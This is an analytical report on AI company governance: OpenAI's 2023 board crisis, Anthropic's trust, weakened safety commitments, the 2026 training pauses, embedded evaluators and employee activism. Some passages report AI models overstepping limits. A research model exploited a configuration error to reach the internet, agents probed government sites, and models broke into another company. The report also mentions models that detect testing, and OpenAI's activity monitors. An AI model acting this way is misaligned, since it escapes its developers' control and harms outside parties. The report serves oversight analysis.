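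The best evidence on the other side concerns OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review, and that what he told her was untrue (Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever included the episode in his memo and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. In his deposition, he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review in the end, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

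In a similar case, Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board had reviewed it. The TechCrunch article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists this among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

Both episodes involve safety, but the issue in each was whether the board could find out what was going on. Neither shows the directors asking Altman to slow down, or Altman refusing. Directors who can't test a model themselves have to rely on the chief executive to tell them whether anyone has tested it. If they think the company may be building something that could kill people, a false answer about testing is much worse than a lie about a product launch. A board of AGI sceptics might have accepted such an answer. Belief in AGI therefore probably made the directors less tolerant of dishonesty, even if they did not disagree with Altman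 about the pace of development.

### Why the dismissal failed

The outside directors held no equity, which was supposed to keep money from influencing them. Many employees did hold equity, and they stood to lose it if OpenAI collapsed. The directors were therefore asking staff to accept a loss that the directors would not share. Protecting equity wasn't everyone's motive. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his own, though his lawyer told him not to reveal what it was worth.

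A threat by 700 people to resign is usually hard to believe, because they can't all find good jobs at once. Microsoft removed that difficulty by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff. It had the money, the chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could move together and continue much the same work under Altman.

Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power (O'Brien, 2023) and had pledged $13 billion. The board had not consulted OpenAI's investors before dismissing Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then publicly backed Altman. Nadella did not need to threaten to switch off the servers, because any successor to Altman would have depended on Microsoft for the computing power to train the next model.

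The directors made things worse by explaining little and never giving the staff an example of what Altman had lied about. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported WilmerHale's finding that they had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company and had given Altman no chance to respond to their concerns. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and put that down to inexperience. But publishing the evidence would have been awkward because much of it came from Murati, whom the board had just put in charge and who was trying to get Altman back. More openness might have won over some employees, but the board would still have lacked another supplier of computing power.

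The directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive, according to *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025). A merger would have gone further than OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which promised to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI. But Microsoft could have blocked a merger under the terms of its 2019 investment, and the staff wanted Altman back.

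At one meeting the executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that it would be consistent. She was right in principle, because OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, and the company could in some circumstances do more for that by closing than by continuing. Sutskever accepted that he could imagine such a case, but thought this was definitely not one. Microsoft's offer supports his view. If OpenAI had collapsed that week, most of its researchers would probably have continued their work at a company with ordinary shareholders and no non-profit in charge, and the board would have had no way to stop them.

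### OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept 26 per cent of the equity. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company under an agreement with California's attorney general. The foundation could therefore still remove a chief executive, but it would now have to act through the directors it appoints.

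The agreement also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the power to order changes to safety procedures. The committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

This power would be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman. If the committee held back one model, employees would not have to choose between the board and their chief executive, and they would keep their jobs and most of the value of their shares. The committee could also cite test results, which are easier to discuss in public than a colleague's screenshots.

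The board would first have to know that something was wrong. Inside the company, an advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Altman or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If Murati's testimony is right, the old safety review had the same weakness, because Altman could misinform people about whether a review meant to check him applied.

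Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, thinks the 2025 agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals would have. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, is an exception and sits only on the foundation's board. Another is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who became a foundation director in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

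There is no public sign that the foundation has removed a director against Altman's wishes, or that the committee has blocked a release he wanted. OpenAI delayed Astra and paused some of its development in 2026, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in either decision. As Aprill points out, companies like OpenAI don't have to disclose much about their governance, so the committee might have used its influence privately.

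### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic had begun a different experiment shortly before the crisis at OpenAI. It issued Class T stock to trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The stock pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Trustees also choose their own successors.

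The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust. In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust were now a majority. But by October one of the trust's seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and the chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie (loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

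An older worry is that shareholders might be able to overrule, change or abolish the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that they apparently could, and criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that any mechanism must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still secret in the weeks before the listing, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article that Bilanz published in German. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large a majority of shareholders it would take to abolish the trust.

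As far as outsiders know, the trustees have never removed a director or overruled Amodei. They may still have influenced him, since directors have a reason to listen to trustees who can replace them. But no known dispute like the one at OpenAI has tested the trust.

### What Anthropic's listing changed

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the trust kept its right to elect most of the board, and the seven co-founders gained a majority of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single new share, held by a company the co-founders own, that carries 50.1 per cent of these votes. Investors who buy ordinary shares can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

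Anthropic also has a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by its strategic business partners. This keeps them out of board elections but does little to limit their practical power, since Microsoft did not need votes to help bring Altman back. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing by the time it filed.

The trust has four board seats, but its control over one of them is limited. If the trustees choose someone for that seat, or remove that person without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网科技, citing TechCrunch. The trust can therefore count on three seats, the founders elect three, and the employees may decide who gets the seventh. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee.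 Many listed companies need an independent nominating committee, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

If the trustees wanted the board to dismiss Dario Amodei, their three secure directors would need a fourth vote, as Toner and her colleagues did in 2023. That vote would have to come from the director in the special seat or from one of the founders' three directors. If the employees backed Amodei as OpenAI's employees backed Altman, the trustees would have trouble putting their own choice in the special seat. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

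Anthropic's employees have a vote, which could make a crisis there less damaging than the one at OpenAI, where employees had to threaten a mass resignation that could have destroyed the company. But the vote also gives people whose savings depend on Anthropic's share price a say over its safeguards. The trustees' lack of a financial stake was supposed to counterbalance that influence.

In October 2026 the trustees were the global health specialist Neil "Buddy" Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He had seen nothing that explicitly requires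 management to defer to the board over whether to release a dangerous model. If Amodei did not bring such a decision to the directors, they would have to learn of it some other way before they could object.

The trust should matter more as the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share disappears and the board divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for outsiders to replace all the directors at once. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. Until then, Anthropic's investors have no more formal power to remove Amodei than OpenAI's had to remove Altman in 2023. Amodei is also safer than Altman was from the body meant to oversee him. OpenAI's board could dismiss Altman outright, while the trustees can count on only three of the four votes they would need to remove Amodei.

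## Safety commitments and what happens to them

Because a board can act only once it knows that something is wrong, people who want caution inside AI companies have also tried to get the companies to make safety commitments in advance. They seek these commitments when no finished model is waiting for release and keeping them does not yet require any sacrifice. In Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, describes the plan as it stood in 2022. Researchers would study the long-term risks, companies would commit to a response if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and legislators could use those commitments as a template for law.

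A company can set up a team that works only on long-term safety, promise a share of its resources to safety, or adopt a rule that requires a safeguard or a pause when a model has a certain capability. The company keeps most of the power over these commitments.

| Instrument | Who decides whether the condition is met | Who can waive it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | Executives, who set its size and remit | Executives, by dissolving the team | Resignations and bad publicity |
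| Share of resources | Whoever allocates the computing power | The same executives, one request at a time | Bad publicity, if somebody talks |
| Capability rule | The company's own testers and executives | Executives, by rejecting advice, or the board, by changing the rule | Bad publicity and, in California, a fine |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or pay up to $1 million per violation. 刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 20 minutes. The law makes it riskier to break a commitment secretly, but a company can still withdraw one by rewriting its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

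### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

That wording tied the promise to the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Suppose the company had 100 units of computing power that year and doubled its supply annually. Keeping the promise in full would take 20 units a year, which would be 20 per cent of the supply in the first year, 2.5 per cent in the fourth, and about 5 per cent over the four years.

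Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. About half a dozen anonymous sources told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never made clear how it would calculate the share. Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI published no figures showing how much the team received. The vagueness of the promise helps to explain how OpenAI could fall short without anybody deciding to break it. If the 20 per cent was due over four years, executives could refuse any particular request and still intend to provide the processors later.

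Leike resigned that month, just after Sutskever. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after founding it. According to Goldman, some of its researchers moved to other teams and continued similar projects. A new safety and security committee would make recommendations to the board. But OpenAI had promised the computing power to the dissolved team's project, so nobody had a claim to it anymore.

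By August 2024, about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still doing so, according to Kokotajlo, an open critic of the company who had left in April. His count excluded people working on the safety of existing models. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small group about 16 months old, and gave its head, Josh Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Both times it moved the remaining staff to other teams.

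Spreading safety researchers around a company has the advantage that they sit next to the people who train the models. But a researcher who reports to the head of a product is badly placed to delay that product. OpenAI's reorganisations kept many of its safety researchers and their projects, but made it harder for the researchers to object as a group. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) looked at disasters in aviation, spaceflight, medicine and finance for lessons that AI developers have not learned. They recommend senior posts dedicated to safety and a culture that rewards "curmudgeons", people who are critical almost to a fault.

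### A halt that OpenAI can end by writing a standard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It sets two thresholds for each. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development. For self-improvement, one sign of Critical capability would be that AI had cut the time between generations of models to a fifth of its 2024 length, for example to about four weeks, and kept it there for several months.

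When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025 it had not yet written that standard. If it still had none when a model reached Critical, it would have to write one with a very capable model half finished, when the lack of a standard would cost the company most. OpenAI's leaders can reject its advisory group's recommendations on this, as they can on releases.

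Under the framework, OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The clause makes sense for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will go to whichever company refuses least, so once a careless rival offers that help, OpenAI's refusal protects few people. The clause makes much less sense for a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds to the risk. If two models each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent. If several companies adopted such clauses, the least careful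 developer would influence everyone's safeguards, although the duty to stay stricter than the rival limits how much those safeguards could weaken.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stricter protection at each level. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, and then only in consultation with governments. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

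In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception, adding that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 it went further and replaced its general promise to pause with a promise to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or until the lead runs out. Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead. The promise doesn't apply if Anthropic is level with its rivals, so it may not apply often, since Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

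Jared Kaplan summarized the company's case when he said that stopping alone would help nobody. The full case had three parts. Tests for dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not adopted rules of their own, though Anthropic had hoped they would. And the security required at the highest levels was probably beyond any single company. In place of the old promise, Anthropic offered more openness, with regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

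Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time magazine that the change showed safety methods falling behind capabilities. He liked the openness but worried that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A more basic objection is that the new version applies when Anthropic has a comfortable lead, and could wait anyway, but not when rivals are close, which is when a promise to pause matters most. Anthropic can answer that, with rivals close, the old promise might have removed the most careful company from the race. That answer relies on the company's founding argument and has the same uncertainties.

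The tests did turn out to be ambiguous, but that doesn't by itself favour a weaker rule. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could act as if it were. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it gave its new model Claude Opus 4 the third level of protection because it could not rule out that the model needed it. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard for that level, so that it no longer had to guard against theft by some of its own employees. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

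### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's rule on Critical capability became relevant on August 7, 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier, OpenAI had stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and it was reviewing the jobs one at a time to decide which could restart.

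OpenAI went further on August 18, when it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold because it first wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the models were aligned. OpenAI now requires such evidence throughout training as well as at the end.

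The company also admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. For Astra, this applies whenever the model uses tools.

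OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covers. This may prove more durable than the 20 per cent promised to Superalignment, although it serves a different purpose. Leike's team had to ask for its share repeatedly, in competition with everyone else. A team that runs a model with tools has to include the monitoring in the run's computing budget, so the computing power used for monitoring grows with OpenAI's use of AI.

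Whether OpenAI obeyed its own framework is debatable. The framework called for a halt. OpenAI stopped many of Astra's jobs but continued some training in environments that met the stricter security requirements, and it put Astra on sale 27 days after the warning. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" is not the same as finding that the model had reached Critical, and that it was free to go on once it had specified stricter safeguards. On that reading, the company wrote the standard in the same weeks that it had to meet it.

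OpenAI cites "great cost and delays" but gives no figure. 刘 reports that Altman expected the pause to affect later releases but not the next model, which suggests that OpenAI avoided the most expensive kind of delay. It had strong reasons not to delay anything. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter, and investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing much more slowly than Anthropic's. Some readers still suspected that the announcement was marketing. Others pointed out that a company could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether this had happened.

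OpenAI had to pause training again a month later. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the second pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* adds that agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Isolating risky work from the internet was one of the main improvements OpenAI had described in August, so that work was incomplete. But the company stopped training when it found this out, with Astra already on the market and rivals close behind.

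### Anthropic postpones a training run

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment. It had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard than it could yet meet. Unlike OpenAI, it said it was not reacting to an incident.

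Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, away from the teams that build models. These moves may well slow development more than the six-week delay, because a postponed training run can catch up once it starts, but people who work on safety indefinitely are not available to build the model after next.

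Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for such a close race. The shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, possibly because investors thought the delay made an expensive accident less likely. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little support to the fear that shareholders will punish a listed company for any restraint. The rise also means that the announcement alone is not proof that the company made a sacrifice.

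Outsiders can't easily verify the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the key paragraph of Amodei's statement. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models. In that case, it would have used its chips for the later stages of training anyway, and the "pause" would be a normal gap in the schedule. Another commenter replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause after such a public statement. That is a reasonable guess about a company with many safety-minded employees, but it assumes that at least one of them would take the risk of speaking out.

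### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies' main answer to the complaint that nobody can check their promises is embedded evaluators, the outsiders with near-employee access whom Amodei called for in September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a model just before release is not enough. The worst loss of control may happen while only the company is using the model. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use. And a model may realise that it is being tested. Apollo sells this kind of work, but OpenAI's experience supports the argument, since no test of a finished model would have found the gap in the monitoring of its training runs.

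On October 15 Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the six have desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. METR will publish its conclusions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to black out certain sensitive findings. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives computing and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. The public would need that kind of information to check whether the pretraining delay was real, so it will probably have to take METR's word for it.

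Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month earlier that METR's word would provide little assurance. METR has too few staff for the job, and it acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also shares a research centre with people from AI laboratories. Gyges points out that accountants would have to stand aside if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that by this standard METR might have to as well. Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

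Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This is the weakest point of Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank but answer to a regulator with legal powers. METR can't order Anthropic to stop a training run, though it can publish, and its removal would also make news. The arrangement makes a broken promise more likely to come to light, which was the main weakness of the older commitments, but it leaves the decision with the company.

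OpenAI followed on November 16, when it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily, but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged on September 12. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a looser pledge by AI companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. It calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still provide the access he promised.

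### Giving way or learning

One reading of this history is that companies keep their commitments until those commitments would constrain them, then find a reason to change them. Another is that companies wrote the early rules knowing little about the systems the rules would cover, and sensibly revised them as they learned more. Revisions would be frequent in either case, so their number isn't evidence for one reading over the other.

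The direction of the changes is more informative, because new knowledge should sometimes show that a danger is greater than people thought, and the company should then tighten its rules even though this hurts it. If companies are merely giving way to pressure, we would expect them to loosen rules shortly before those rules would have stopped something. The reasons a company gives also help. If it says its tests show that a safeguard is unnecessary, others can check that claim about the danger. If it says its rivals have not adopted the safeguard, that would be just as true if the danger had doubled.

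Judged this way, OpenAI's promise of computing power to Superalignment gave way, because nobody at the company announced a discovery that alignment needed fewer chips. Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 also looks like giving way, mostly because of the timing. Its revision of February 2026 is mixed. Anthropic had learned of problems with the tests, but its other reasons concerned governments, rivals and what one company could sustain, and it did not claim that its models had proved safer than expected.

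The following autumn, however, OpenAI extended its monitoring at considerable expense, and Anthropic raised the standard for its next model and then waited because it had not met it. These decisions do not fit a pattern of companies giving way. Oddly, Anthropic held back a training run nine months after dropping its general promise to do so. The written commitment seems to have mattered less than what its leaders believed at the time, and Amodei had come to believe that AI was speeding up dangerously. The written rule probably mattered more at OpenAI, since the Critical threshold gave staff an agreed reason to slow Astra down, even if they did not follow it exactly.

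Experience in other industries suggests that even insiders can find it hard to tell learning from experience apart from getting used to a risk. Kroll and colleagues draw on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until engineers and managers treated a warning sign as normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. They thought they were learning from experience. An AI company could make the same mistake if it relaxed a rule each time a model caused no disaster.

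Boeing made a related mistake with the 737 MAX. Under commercial pressure, it argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because a similar one had worked on a military tanker, although the two differed in important ways. Likewise, the fact that safeguards worked on one AI model is weak evidence that they will work on a more capable one. Kroll and colleagues reject the debate about risks from hypothetical future AI as a distraction, but their lesson still applies because it concerns how organisations treat bad news. They also cite an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". This fits OpenAI better than either reading does, since the company tightened its rules after its models had broken into another company.

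A company can guard against gradually weakening its safety commitments by writing down, before a rule constrains it, what evidence would justify relaxing that rule, and by letting someone else judge whether that evidence exists. The absence of a disaster so far should not count. If Anthropic extends its delay in January while a rival releases a stronger model, that would be good evidence that its standards can survive competition. If it rewords the standard in December and then starts on time, that would be evidence against. OpenAI has said it will revise its Preparedness Framework, which still requires a halt when AI can fully automate AI research. Its leaders expect to get closer to that threshold, so it matters a good deal whether the framework still requires a halt when they do.

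## What employees can change: scarce skills, open letters and resignations

When a company weakens a safety commitment, its employees are often the first to notice. They can leave, or they can stay and object, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty, or attachment to the company, keeps people from leaving as soon as they are unhappy, which gives their objections time to work.

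Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service would have complained the loudest, but they had already switched to lorries, and the railway could survive without their money. Exit can also strengthen voice, because managers pay more attention to someone who might leave. Employees therefore tend to have the most influence while they are still at the company and can credibly threaten to leave.

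In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft and got Altman reinstated. They used their power against a board that was trying to hold him to account, so powerful employees do not necessarily make a company more cautious.

### Why top researchers are hard to replace

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist, attributes researchers' power to supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary software company, but building frontier models may require a doctorate-level background and the ability to run clusters of chips on a scale nobody has tried. People with those skills take years to train. An accomplished technologist told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had grown.

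When the commentary appeared, standout researchers earned $5 million or more a year. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that in 2025 companies competing for staff raised pay packages for the most sought-after researchers to hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

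High pay suggests that a company would lose a lot if a researcher left, but it also means the researcher has more to lose by leaving. Employees' shares usually vest, or become theirs to keep, over several years. Suppose someone has $40 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If they leave after one year, they give up $30 million. A rival may compensate them for that loss, but nobody will if they leave the industry. Unvested equity therefore deters people from quitting on principle more than it deters them from taking a better job. Some top researchers, who already had the most power, get favourable vesting schedules, so they give up less if they leave.

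Confidentiality also limits employees' influence. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous usually can't publish the test results that would convince outsiders. After leaving, they can no longer see unreleased models or follow internal discussions, and their knowledge soon goes out of date because the field moves so fast. This gives employees who want to keep watching the most capable systems a reason to limit their criticism so that they keep their jobs.

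The Brookings commentary also admits that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone. Executives control the training budgets, and when people resign because they can't change the company's direction, others take their places. A manager can also give a refused task to a colleague, so refusing works only if many people do it together and trust each other not to back down.

The author expected researchers' power to grow as the technology advanced. It could instead shrink if AI takes over more of AI research, because a company that needs fewer researchers is harmed less when some leave. Employees who want to slow recursive self-improvement would then have the most leverage before it gets far.

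### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company released most former employees from the promise.

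Agreements like these kept people who left from explaining their reasons publicly, though Jan Leike did criticise OpenAI in public when he resigned that month. Fortune (2024) reported that Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who also left, suggested the company was sowing divisions internally. If she was right, such divisions would have made it harder for employees to act together.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about broke no law. They wanted AI companies to make four promises:

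- The company would not enforce any agreement that forbids criticism about risks.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- The company would support open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets.
- The company would not punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

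The last promise is the hardest for a company to make, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed. OpenAI backed down on its exit agreements after the press coverage and before the letter, so the letter didn't cause that change.

### The July 2026 letter

Two years later, a much larger and more senior group of frontier company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It came out on July 28, 2026, with 1,134 signatures and later had 1,171. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They reasoned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

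Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the signatories wanted the option to slow down in case the world needed it, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Other signatories included Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

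These names make the letter more credible as a warning but weaker as an example of employees putting pressure on their employers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their staff risked little by signing. The request went to the government, and neither company had to change anything to support it. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, who threatened to leave, the July 2026 signatories made no threats.

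The letter could still be useful, because people who privately favour slowing down may not know how many of their colleagues agree. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate, and because he wanted them to start designing ways to do so before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and arguing that survival depends on coordinating to slow it down. The signatories agreed that the world should be able to slow AI down, but some wanted to use that ability much sooner than others.

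### Coxon and Robinson resign

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, resigned on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and left the AI industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his reasons. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operated under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop self-improving superintelligence.

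Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Curi reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. Anthropic could more easily dismiss a departing researcher as disgruntled than Hubinger, who runs its alignment research.

Coxon's resignation probably drew attention to a change that had already begun. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days of it, but he had signed the July letter before then, and Pachocki had published his own warning two days before Coxon resigned. Amodei gave the acceleration of AI and the Hugging Face incident as the reasons for his timing.

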